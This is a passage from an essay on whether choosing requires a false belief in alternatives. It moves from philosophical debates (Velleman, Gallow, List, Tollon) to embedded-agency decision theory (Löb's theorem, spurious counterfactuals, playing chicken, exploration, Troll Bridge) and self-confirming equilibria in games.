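Fernandes has two main objections to the account. One is that it covers too much. When Tamsin trusts her partner's forecast that she will go to bed, her belief makes itself true, and the same might have happened if he had told her that she would take a bath. So she has epistemic freedom even over beliefs that she simply forms on the evidence, and epistemic freedom can't explain why decisions in particular feel free.

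The other objection is that Velleman's agents are not entitled to these beliefs. Tamsin's son Carlo has noticed that he always gets the Christmas present he expects, because Tamsin finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believed that he would get a toy bear, he would be right, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to believe it now. The same is true of Tamsin's beliefs about what she will do before she has decided.

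Fernandes traces both problems to a hidden assumption that people seem able to believe things at will. In one example, Raamy is so stubborn that he would swim in a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to, but he knows he is too frightened to form that belief. He doesn't feel free to swim, even though believing he will swim would make him do it. To explain why not, Velleman would have to add that people feel free only when they seem able to adopt the belief, which is close to what he set out to explain.

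These objections are convincing, but they don't support the view that the illusion is useful. They count against Velleman's explanation of why choices feel open, and Fernandes's preferred explanation doesn't require false beliefs either.

### A machine that chooses

Drescher describes an agent in a simulated world. The program sets how the world begins and how each moment follows from the one before, so only one course of events is possible. The agent stands between fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

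Drescher holds that choosing consists of this computation. Some people object that the agent isn't really choosing, because the program already settles the outcome. He replies that, by the same reasoning, a machine that adds up a list of numbers isn't really adding. Working out what the fall would involve is useful to the agent even though the fall never happens, because doing so is what prevents it.

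The agent in this story does not need a false belief. "If I moved left, I would fall" and "if I moved right, I would get the fruit" are both true. The agent must still treat both moves as candidates. The online essay *Possibility and Could-ness* points out that a planning algorithm must label its basic actions as reachable, or it will have nothing to search. If "reachable" means that the exact past and the laws of nature permit the action, the label is false of moving left. But the algorithm uses the label only to select actions to evaluate. A programmer could change the label to "evaluate this one", and the agent would still go right, for the same reasons and just as quickly.

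Drescher says that an agent of this kind will achieve more than a fatalist, who thinks there is no point in doing anything in particular because nothing can change what will happen. He is surely right, but the comparison may give an illusion of freedom too much credit. The fatalist is right that nothing can change what will happen in the simulated world. He does badly because he wrongly infers that his actions don't matter, when whether he eats depends on which way he walks. An agent that knew its world was deterministic, and compared the two moves anyway, would get the fruit.

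### What else would have been different

Drescher admits that he has no full theory of what "would be the case if" means, and determinism makes such a theory hard to give. Suppose a woman takes option a when she might have taken b. If determinism is true, the beginning of the universe and the laws of nature guaranteed that she would take a. If she had taken b, either the beginning or the laws would have been different, and it is unclear which.

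Gallow lists three natural answers to the question of what would have been so if someone in a deterministic world had chosen differently: no law of nature would have been broken, the beginning of the universe would have been the same, and something would have been different, if only her choice. These answers conflict if we also accept that when two things would each have been so, anything that follows from both together would have been so. Unbroken deterministic laws and an unchanged beginning together imply that everything happens as it actually did, which contradicts the third answer.

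David Lewis gave up the claim about laws. He held that if she had taken b, a small miracle (a violation of the actual laws) would have occurred shortly beforehand. Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the beginning, and holds that if she had taken b, the universe would have been at least slightly different all the way back.

Either answer can cost a causal decision theorist money. In a case that Gallow adapts from Arif Ahmed, the theorist is certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever violates them. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. Since she is certain there will be no miracle, she should take a.

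Suppose she assesses the bets in Lewis's way. When she expects to take a, she thinks that a would pay $10, but that if she took b, a miracle would occur and b would pay $11. When she expects to take b, she thinks that b would pay $1, but that if she took a, a miracle would occur and a would pay nothing. Since b looks a dollar better either way, she takes it. No miracle occurs, and she gets $1. A similar pair of bets on how the universe began raises the same problem for Dorr's answer.

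This is a rare case in which a false belief in alternatives is profitable. Suppose the woman wrongly believes that the laws leave her choice open but is still certain that nothing violates them. Then she has no reason to think that taking the other bet would require a miracle. She expects $10 from a and $1 from b, so she takes a and is $9 better off than when she believed the truth.

| What she believes about the laws | What she thinks if she had chosen differently | Bet she takes | Payoff |
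|---|---|---|---|
| They settle her choice (true) | There would have been a miracle | b | $1 |
| They leave her choice open (false) | There would have been no miracle | a | $10 |
| They settle her choice (true) | Laws and beginning would have been the same | a | $10 |

The last row gives Gallow's own solution, which is to assess these conditionals by holding fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Her choice influences neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe, so both stay the same when she imagines taking b. She gets the $10 without any false belief about herself. The false belief in the middle row makes up for a faulty way of assessing conditionals, much as the student's overestimate made up for her weak will.

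The drawback of Gallow's solution is that he has to reject the principle about combining answers. A woman who accepts his solution can say that the laws would have held and that the beginning would have been the same, but she can't combine these claims to draw the usual conclusions. Fourny (2018) accepts a similar limitation in a model of games in which all the players know all the strategies in every possible world. The players' grasp of logical consequences weakens with each further counterfactual step, until they reach worlds in which anything is logically possible. In both approaches, the agent keeps her knowledge but uses a weaker logic to reason about what she will not do.

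Some philosophers don't think such bets should influence decision theory. Joyce denies that they are genuine decisions, and Dorr doubts that we can trust our judgements about such strange situations. If they are right, causal decision theorists don't need a new account of conditionals, and the bets no longer provide an example of a profitable false belief.

### Whether the alternatives are real

List agrees with Gilboa that decision theory needs agents with more than one option. He thinks this is evidence that the options exist. If he is right, a belief in alternatives may be useful because it is true.

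Decision theorists represent a choice as a tree whose branches are the actions open to the agent, and then say which path would be rational. List argues that this would be pointless if only one path were possible, because the advice would be trivial if it recommended that path and impossible to follow if it recommended another.

He also asks how economists would interpret their data if people never had alternatives. Suppose an economist records that a shopper takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, and takes the banana when offered only a banana and a coconut. Without alternatives, the economist would have to rewrite the second entry as something like "when she falsely thought that a banana and a coconut were possible, only the banana was." The economist could no longer tell what the options were from the fruit on the table, because the options would depend on the shopper's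 mistaken beliefs. It would also be hard to say that Alice, who takes an apple, and Bob, who takes a banana, had faced the same choice.

On a simpler reading of the economist's records, however, the coconut is on offer if the shopper would get it by reaching for it. The economist can check this by making sure the coconut isn't stuck to the bowl, and it can be true even if the shopper's brain and the laws of nature guarantee that she will reach for the banana. Alice and Bob face the same choice if reaching for each fruit would have the same result for both of them. This reading doesn't require anyone to believe anything false or to have alternatives in the strong sense.

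List would probably repeat his objection to the conditional analysis, which is that under that analysis a shopper with an unshakable horror of coconuts still has the coconut as an option. The objection is fair if the question is whether to blame her for not taking it. It matters less to an economist, who can record that she was offered a coconut and never took one.

List infers that the assumption is true from its usefulness, just as physicists infer that gravity or the Higgs boson exists, by treating what the best explanations need as probably real. He thinks it inconsistent to accept this reasoning in physics and reject it in the study of human behaviour. But if reading a shopper's option as "what she would get if she reached for it" explains the same behaviour, the best explanations don't need anything stronger. The argument is also about what economists have to assume, and a shopper could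 fit their theory exactly without having any view about whether she could have done otherwise.

### Whether the illusion is innocent

Saul Smilansky accepts that people hold false beliefs about their freedom and thinks this may be for the best. As Tollon (2023) explains in *Free Will as an Epistemically Innocent False Belief*, Smilansky calls such a belief an illusion because people hold it despite stronger evidence against it, without being fully aware that it is false. Defences of this type appeal to practical benefits, such as supporting moral responsibility and the idea that people deserve praise or punishment.

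An illusion in this sense depends on people not examining it closely, so it is unlikely to survive self-inspection. Its benefits are also largely social. Someone who privately saw through the illusion would still live among people who kept their promises and felt guilty when they didn't. Perhaps society needs most people to believe in their own freedom, but that wouldn't show that the belief helps any one person choose better.

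Tollon defends the belief on other grounds. He supposes for the sake of argument that it is false, and asks whether it could nevertheless help people to acquire true beliefs. He borrows the idea of *epistemic innocence* from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. A false belief is innocent in this sense if it meets two conditions:

- It gives the agent a significant epistemic benefit when she adopts it.
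- No other belief that would give her the same benefit is available to her at that time.

The standard example is BX, a musician who became quadriplegic in a car accident. His partner left him soon afterwards, and he developed the delusion that they were still together. The delusion may have kept him willing to talk to his doctors, who taught him how to live with his injuries.

Tollon thinks belief in free will has several modest benefits. It gives people a more coherent sense of who they are, which makes them readier to seek out new experiences. It also gives them a feeling of control, which tends to go with good mental health. He cites a 1977 study of people recently paralysed in accidents, in which those who held themselves responsible coped better than those who blamed chance or someone else. Finally, the belief encourages people to give reasons for what they do, which can reveal their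 biases. He describes academics who rated men's applications above women's when only the applicant's gender differed, and who explained that the men were more competent. An academic who is asked for her reasons may have to defend a bias she didn't know she had.

None of this clearly requires a false belief about alternatives. An accident victim who thinks "I was responsible" may be right about what caused the accident, and the study did not compare true and false beliefs about whether he could have acted differently. The academic can benefit from a colleague's question as long as criticism can change her ranking, which could be true even if the past and the laws of nature settled both the question and her reply. Tollon deliberately leaves open what free will is, and takes belief in it to concern control, knowledge and action in general. Much of what people believe about their control over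 their actions is true under determinism, and the benefits may well come from those true beliefs.

Tollon concedes that the requirement that no alternative is available is the weakest part of his case. Many people don't believe in free will, and they seem able to enjoy the same benefits. He replies that the requirement concerns particular people, and that for some of them the belief may be the only way to get those benefits. He argues that any other account of their actions is *explanatorily unavailable* to these people, meaning that they would dismiss it as too implausible to take seriously. If you find porcupine quills in your garden and bark missing from a tree, you don't consider that a fairy might have left the quills and cut the bark with a hunting knife. In the same way, someone who constantly feels free may be unable to take seriously the idea that she isn't.

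The condition counts only other *beliefs* as alternatives, so it leaves out supposition. Yet an agent can compare the bills by supposing that she takes the $5, without believing that she could have taken it. Read literally, the condition could therefore count a false belief as having no alternative even when the agent didn't need it. The condition should count any means of getting the same benefit as an alternative, including supposition and true beliefs such as "if I took the $5, I would have $5." The false belief would then fail the condition for the task of comparing options.

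A false belief in alternatives may give people more confidence or sense of control than merely supposing that they have alternatives. Supposing that one is in control is unlikely to calm anyone's nerves, just as a lawyer is unlikely to steady himself in court by supposing that he usually wins. A true belief that one's efforts make a difference might have the same effect as the false belief, or it might be less comforting. That is a question about psychology that philosophical argument can't settle.

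Argument can settle whether *every* agent that chooses must believe something false about its alternatives, because one coherent counterexample shows that the answer is no. Drescher's agent is a counterexample, since it compares the fruit with the cliff and picks the better result using only true conditionals. But Drescher does not say that it can read its own program. An agent that could might prove that it would go right before it had worked out what would happen if it went left, and its comparison might then go wrong in ways that would not arise for an agent with less self-knowledge.

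## Proofs about programs that reason about their own choices

Drescher's agent is in much the same position as Alexei, the video game player in *Embedded Agency*, who presses buttons and watches a screen. The game responds to each press in a fixed way, so he can work out what a press would do without thinking about his own brain. A robot called Emmy has a harder task because she is part of the world she is trying to affect. Her action is a fact about that world, and she may be able to deduce it in advance.

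Researchers call agents like Emmy *embedded agents*. A simple way to study them is to write one as a short program, give it access to its own source code, and work out what it can prove about itself.

### How a program can prove its way to the $5

*Embedded Agency* sets out the choice between the two bills as a pair of programs, which come to this:

```
world():
    if agent() = 10, return 10
    if agent() = 5, return 5

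agent():
    search all proofs up to some length for a proof that
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
        where x is greater than y
    if there is one, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

world() returns the amount of money the agent gets. The agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express claims about programs by coding the programs as numbers. Each "if" is a material conditional, so it is true whenever its first part is false.

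If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5 bill. This is surprising because the $5 bill is worth less than the $10 bill, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

This follows from Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Under the theorem, for any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they also prove P. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" seems like something good axioms should prove about every statement, including false ones.

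The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P." Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable. "L is provable" is also provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together these make P provable, so P is true by the assumption about P. We have shown that if L is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Therefore L is provable, and P follows.

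For the two bills, let P be "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. The axioms can prove step 4, because they can trace what the agent's code does. By Löb's theorem, they prove P.
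6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers the fact that the agent's search has to stop somewhere.

The agent has proved "If I take the $10, I get nothing", which is true as a material conditional because the agent doesn't take the $10. Its mistake is to use this as an outcome counterfactual. If the agent had taken the $10, it would have had $10. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of conditional a *spurious counterfactual*. It holds only because the agent never takes the action, and it misleads the agent when it chooses.

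Evidence doesn't correct the error, because the agent receives the $5 it expected and never sees what the other bill would have brought. Further thought doesn't correct it either. The agent can also prove from the code of world() that "if I take the $10, I get $10," but the two conditionals don't contradict each other. Together they imply only that the agent doesn't take the $10, which is true.

The example may look rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 if it doesn't. *Embedded Agency* admits this and considers a fairer agent, which looks for any proof of what the two bills yield and takes the one that is better according to that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each bill yields its face value. But if the world's code is harder to predict, the straightforward proof gets longer while the spurious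 one hardly does, since the spurious proof doesn't require working out what the world would do. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out when this happens for one type of agent in *UDT with Known Search Order*. "UDT" is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. For each act, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this act, I get this payoff" is provable. He gave the agent an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable, so the length of the search doesn't matter.

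For the two bills, his theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it considers for the $10 bill is below $5 and also below the first payoff it considers for the $5 bill. So an agent that first considers a payoff of $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill takes the $5, while one that first considers $10 for both takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen attributes the danger to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it would find proofs if they existed.

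### Playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen reports that Vladimir Nesov suggested a fix. Before the agent looks at any payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act at once. Researchers call this *playing chicken with the universe*.

An agent with sound axioms never has to carry out the rule, so the rule is less reckless than it sounds. If the axioms proved that the agent would not take the $10, the rule would make the agent take it, and the axioms would have proved something false. So no such proof exists. This also rules out a proof of the spurious counterfactual "if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can always prove "if I take the $10, I get $10", and the two statements together would prove that it doesn't take the $10. The agent can therefore prove only the right payoff for each bill, and it takes the $10.

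Vladimir Slepnev described an agent of this type in 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and gave it Newcomb's problem. The world's program runs the agent's code to determine whether the opaque box contains $1 million. The agent can prove that it gets $1 million if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

Benson-Tilsen also proved that his type of agent has no real alternative to this rule. The only search order that guarantees the best act, whatever the payoffs are, starts with the highest possible payoff for every act. This has the same effect as playing chicken. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't perform an act, it could also prove that the act would bring the highest payoff, because anything follows from a false premise. It would then perform one of the acts it had proved it wouldn't perform, which is impossible if its axioms are sound.

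An agent that plays chicken still treats the $5 as possible, in the sense that its axioms don't rule it out. By a basic theorem of logic, some mathematical structure must then satisfy all the axioms and have the agent take the $5. In the ordinary whole numbers the agent takes the $10, so any such structure must be a *nonstandard model* of arithmetic, which contains extra numbers larger than every ordinary one. The axioms treat proofs as numbers, so an extra number can count as a proof even though nobody could ever write that proof down. In the models where the agent takes the $5, such a number counts as a proof that it won't, which triggers the chicken rule.

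So when this agent considers taking the $5, it is in effect considering a world in which its own logic has gone wrong. That does no harm here, because a $5 bill is worth $5 in such a world too. The agent also doesn't have to believe anything false. Its axioms leave open which bill it will take, although someone outside who trusts the axioms can prove that it will take the $10. Gilboa wanted theorists to stop assuming that players know their own choices, and playing chicken is a way to design a player that doesn't.

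Benson-Tilsen was not satisfied with this, because he thought the agent seemed to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He also wasn't sure that it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. An agent reviewing its code might notice that the rule never seems to do anything and delete it to save time, which would bring back the spurious proofs.

In the comments on *Musings on Exploration*, one reader argues that a more careful agent could recognise that, without the rule, it would lose its ability to reason about acts it doesn't take. The reader compares keeping the rule to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In both cases, the agent benefits from being disposed to do something odd in a situation it may never meet. If this is right, the agent could examine the rule, know exactly why it has it, and still keep it. But nobody in that exchange offers a proof. The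 agent can't even prove from its own axioms that the rule will never be triggered, because that would amount to proving those axioms consistent. Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

The rule also applies only to the agent's own choice, and only before the agent has made it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a program that would be paid 3 for answering "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low", but always answers "Low". Suppose someone uses the same proof method to find which answer would have been best for the program. They can easily prove that the program doesn't answer "Medium", and therefore that it gets 3 if it does, so the method may recommend "Medium".

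An agent that looks back on its own choice has the same difficulty, because it knows which act it took. Playing chicken gives an agent options to compare before it acts, but not the counterfactuals about outcomes that it would need in order to learn from the choice afterwards.

### Taking every action now and then

Agents that work with probabilities can go wrong in a similar way, even if they are slightly uncertain about what they will do. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Its probability of going right isn't zero, so it can calculate what to expect if it does. But it expects that it would then be insane, and that this would turn out badly. If that is why it always goes left, it is avoiding a path that may be good.

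In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Scott Garrabrant describes an agent that gets its probabilities from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which traders who bet badly lose their money and influence on the prices.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The market's estimates follow these bets, so the agent takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and its bets about the $10 are called off because the agent didn't take it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. Its false forecast about the $10 is never tested, and a rival with an accurate forecast can't win money from it.

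A reader suggested having the market always give each act some minimum probability. Another reader pointed out that this wouldn't cost the trader anything, because a bet conditional on taking the $10 is settled only if the agent takes it. So the error survives even if the agent falsely believes that it might take the $10 at any moment.

Making the agent take every action occasionally, with some small probability ε, does work. This method, called *epsilon-exploration*, resembles the small random mistakes that game theorists use to give players a reason to plan for unlikely moves. It also makes the agent's belief that it might take either bill true. The trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. If it still takes the $5 in 1% of rounds, it averages $9.95 per round.

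*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it might treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds. A good way to prevent this is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which is very close to playing chicken.

The agent's payoff estimates are still poor for rare actions. The agent estimates an action's expected payoff by dividing the action's contribution to the agent's average payoff by the action's probability. *Musings on Exploration* points out that this magnifies errors. If the probability is 0.001, an error of one cent in the contribution becomes an error of $10 in the estimate.

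There is a deeper problem if something in the world can predict the agent. Garrabrant considers an agent that gets a small reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one for being the sort of agent a predictor expects to take the $5. Suppose that it keeps whichever bill it takes and also gets $100 multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor knows the agent's habits but not when it will explore. If the agent departs from its usual choice in 1% of rounds, its payoffs are:

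| Usual choice | Payoff in a usual round | Payoff in an exploratory round |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 + 99 = $104 | 10 + 99 = $109 |
| $10 | 10 + 1 = $11 | 5 + 1 = $6 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it sees that taking the $10 pays $5 more. So it comes to take the $10 nearly every time and gets about $11 a round, when it could have had about $104. Its experiments correctly measured what happens when it takes the $10 unexpectedly, but not what happens when it does so habitually.

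*Embedded Agency* gives the more familiar example of a security guard who finds that a single theft on a whim goes unpunished. If he concluded that he should steal regularly, an employer who was a good judge of character would never hire him.

Exploration is also dangerous when some actions can't be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when already near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random symbols. If each decision carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal experiment, an agent that makes a thousand decisions has about a 63% chance of destroying itself. The essay predicts that any capable agent would remove the exploration rule from its own code.

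It proposes that an agent should explore only if it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and doesn't expect the action to be a trap. If it suspects a trap, it could ask a human what to do. Commenters add that an agent with a very large memory could simulate a slightly smaller version of itself and learn from what happens when that version explores.

But if an agent explores only when it thinks exploring is worthwhile, its beliefs can keep it from exploring. *Musings on Exploration* cites work by Leike and Hutter on AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment. If AIXI starts out giving a high enough probability to a world that sends it to hell for departing from some list of actions, it follows the list forever, even if the threat is imaginary, because it never considers the threat worth checking.

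### Troll Bridge

A puzzle by Sam Eisenstat shows that even playing chicken can lead an agent to a spurious conclusion. In the version *Troll Bridge* gives, an agent wants to cross a bridge that a troll is watching. The agent gets +10 for crossing safely and 0 for not crossing. If the agent crosses and the axioms of its logic are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

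If the axioms are consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe those of Peano arithmetic are, the bridge is safe. The agent looks for a proof of each act's payoff and chooses the act with the higher one, in a way that avoids the mistake with the two bills.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It would do so only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing.
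3. Those two proofs together prove that it doesn't cross. But since it does cross, and its axioms can trace its code, they also prove that it crosses. So the axioms are inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing yields −10.

The agent can also prove that staying put yields 0, so it stays put.

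This agent understandably doesn't cross. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. Strangely, it becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion, rather than remaining unsure. An agent with an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent would cross, provided the troll was still checking only Peano arithmetic. That true belief about its logic would be worth 10 to the agent, though the troll could respond by checking the stronger axioms as well.

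One might hope an agent that weighs probabilities would do better. Suppose it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, except that it crosses at once if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. This exception is its version of playing chicken, and the troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. If the agent were 99% sure that crossing would be safe, the expected payoff of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

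But suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has the lower expected payoff, so the agent could cross only because it had given crossing a probability of zero. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing yields −10. It would not cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it treats that loss as certain.

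Experience may not protect the agent either. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores at random might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then stop for good once it discovered the argument against crossing. A simple learning algorithm that never reasons about its own code can cross if it starts optimistic enough, since the troll has no reason to interfere with its ordinary crossings. It does better because it doesn't accept the argument, and its optimism about the bridge is correct.

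One commenter finds the agent's reasoning sensible, since the agent could cross only if its logic had gone wrong. *Troll Bridge* replies by comparing the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because she would have to be mad to play it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. This is a mistake, because she has to work out what the move would do before she can tell whether it is mad.

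*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents an earlier form of the puzzle and makes a similar diagnosis. The agent supposes that it crosses, infers what must have caused it to cross, and treats the bad news about that cause as a reason not to cross. Causal decision theory forbids reasoning backward from an act to its causes in this way, but according to the essay, nobody yet has a good equivalent rule for reasoning about logic.

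*Musings on Exploration* treats this problem as less serious, because someone could design a similar troll to punish almost any method of exploring. An agent can't learn what an action does if the world changes the result whenever the agent experiments. This is a fair defence of exploration, but it doesn't make the agent's certainty about the explosion any more reasonable.

### Alternatives to impossible worlds

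All these agents have to reason about a program doing something that it provably doesn't do. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to describe what would happen in such a case, called a *logical counterfactual*, but no account is generally accepted. If a robot's source code makes it take the $10, a world in which that same code makes it take the $5 contains a contradiction. Some researchers think it is better not to use such worlds at all.

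Jessica Taylor has described a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. While the robot is uncertain what it will do, it reasons from each possibility. The view fits the agent that plays chicken very well, but it has two weaknesses. Once the robot knows what it did, it can no longer say what another action would have achieved. Two observers who know different amounts about its code may also disagree about whether it chose well, and no fact would settle their disagreement.

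Another approach lets the source code depend on what the robot does. If the robot had taken the $5, it would have had different code and would have found that code when it inspected itself. Such a world contains no contradiction. This approach is similar to Dorr's view that a different choice would have required a slightly different past.

This avoids the spurious proof, because a proof about the robot's actual code doesn't show what a robot with different code would get. But it may lead the robot to consider odd worlds. Suppose the robot has chosen between the same two paths a thousand times and has learned that the left one gives a higher reward. A robot that would still go right must have an unusual program, and perhaps an unusual history. If such robots mostly lived in worlds where the right path gave a reward of 100, the actual robot might go right too. It would be choosing a path because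 of the sort of robot that takes it, like the agent that avoids a path because only a damaged robot would take it.

A more practical suggestion is for the program to prove what the world would return if it ran an edited copy of the program that simply takes the $5, and then do the same for the $10, rather than reason about what follows if its own code returns 5. It is easy to prove what these copies would get, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the copies don't search for proofs.

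Benson-Tilsen had already remarked that an agent could evaluate its options correctly in this way. He set the method aside because he wanted to study agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logic alone. For example, if the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its exact twin, editing one player's code leaves the other's unchanged. Defecting then looks better, so both players defect and miss the larger payoff for mutual cooperation. The method amounts to a form of causal decision theory, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

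People seem to do something similar easily, as Gilboa does when he thinks about jumping out of the window. One suggestion is that they imagine themselves from the outside, using the same abilities they use to predict other people. That would explain why being certain of what they will do doesn't interfere with their reasoning, though it leaves open how a program could do the same.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a way for the agent to cross the troll's bridge without changing its logic. The agent would have two estimates of what crossing yields. One is its ordinary conditional expectation, which must be consistent with whatever the agent proves. The other is an outcome counterfactual, which the agent uses to choose. Suppose the counterfactual estimates are +10 for crossing and 0 for staying put.

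The troll's argument starts from the assumption that crossing provably yields −10. The ordinary estimate then falls to −10, but the agent still crosses because its separate estimate remains +10. Since the agent is crossing because crossing looks good, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the payoff is +10. The argument therefore fails, so the agent never proves that crossing is bad, and its two estimates never actually disagree.

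That agreement matters because, the essay argues, an agent with two conflicting estimates would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. So the estimates must match in practice but still be able to differ within a supposition. The essay doesn't yet have a construction that achieves this.

### Which false conditionals do harm

Many false conditionals about untaken actions are harmless. *Embedded Agency* points out that someone asked to imagine taking the $5 might say "I'd have to be blind!" This may be absurd, but it still makes the $5 look bad, so she takes the $10. A false conditional does harm when it makes the best action look worse than another. Believing "if I take the $10, I get nothing" costs the agent $5, and believing "if I cross, the bridge blows up" makes it forgo a payoff of 10.

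Optimistic errors are easier to discover than pessimistic ones. An agent that wrongly thinks an untaken action would have a high payoff tends to take it and find out, which is why Benson-Tilsen's agent is safe if it considers the highest payoffs first. But an optimistic error can do far more harm than a pessimistic one if the action is a trap.

Leaving an action open until the comparison is finished helps with the two bills, but neither agent needs a false belief to get this benefit. The axioms of the agent that plays chicken don't settle what it will do, and the agent that explores does take each bill from time to time. To drive out Garrabrant's trader, the agent had to actually take the $10, not merely believe that it might.

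## Game models in which false beliefs about unplayed moves pay and persist

An agent with a false belief about a $10 bill hurts only itself, because the bill is worth the same whatever the agent believes. But other people respond to what they think an agent would do, so a false belief about a move that nobody makes can sometimes earn its holder money.

In game theory, a player's *strategy* is a plan that gives an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points the game never reaches. A chess player's strategy, for example, includes her reply to an opening that nobody ever plays against her. She and her opponents can go years without finding out that they are wrong about how she would reply.

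### A price war that never happens

Suppose a baker owns the only bakery in town. Each year a different newcomer decides whether to open a second one for that year. If she does, the baker either shares the market with her or starts a price war.

| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Baker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She stays out | 0 | 4 |
| She enters and he shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| She enters and he starts a price war | −1 | 1 |

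Once a newcomer has opened her shop, the baker shares the market because he would rather earn 2 than 1. Newcomers who know this always enter, so he earns 2 a year.

Now suppose the baker sincerely believes that he would start a price war. At the end of each quiet year he thinks, "Had you entered, I would have fought." He is wrong, because if a shop did open across the street, he would look at his accounts and share the market. But newcomers can tell what he believes, so they expect a price war and stay out. He earns 4 a year, instead of the 2 he would have earned with an accurate self-model.

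The baker's false belief is about himself, but it is not a belief that he could have done otherwise. If a newcomer thinks he would fight with probability f, she expects 2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f from entering, so she stays out only if f is more than two-thirds. Learning that he *could* start a price war wouldn't deter her, since that may be true of a baker who never would.

The belief may not last. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a newcomer enters by mistake. The first time this happens, the baker shares the market, and nobody in town believes in the price war again. Until then, he earns 2 a year more than he would have with an accurate belief. There are 0.95/0.05 = 19 such years on average, so his expected gain is 38. If ε is the yearly chance of a mistake, the expected gain is 2(1 − ε)/ε, which is 198 when ε is 1% and 8 when ε is 20%.

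The newcomers also have to be able to detect the baker's belief, or it can't influence them. But if they know his payoffs too, and that he will act on them when the time comes, they can work out that he would share the market, and they will enter. If they are easy to fool, a baker who knows the truth can pretend to believe in the price war and earn the same 4 a year.

A baker with an accurate self-model can do better still by signing a binding contract to pay 2 to charity if he ever shares the market. Sharing would then leave him with 0 and a price war with 1, so he really would fight. Allowing for mistaken entries, he earns 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 a year while the contract lasts. If the contract is free, his average total overtakes the mistaken baker's in the third year. After a hundred years his expected gain is 185, against about 38 from the false belief. So the false belief is better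 only if binding contracts are unavailable, too expensive, or needed for only a year or two.

### Why nobody finds out

Each newcomer also falsely believes that if she had entered, she would have faced a price war. For her this is an outcome counterfactual, and believing it keeps her from earning 2. She never discovers her mistake because she never enters.

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave a general account of such situations. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to what she believes about the other players, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the course of play. They may be wrong about the rest. The same economists give a formal version, Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. Let s be a player's strategy and μ her belief about how the others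 play. Then

- s is a best response to μ, and
- μ is correct at every point that the players reach with positive probability.

In the more familiar Nash equilibrium, the belief μ must be correct at every point in the game. The condition on μ in a self-confirming equilibrium defines exactly what it means for a belief to be stable against evidence.

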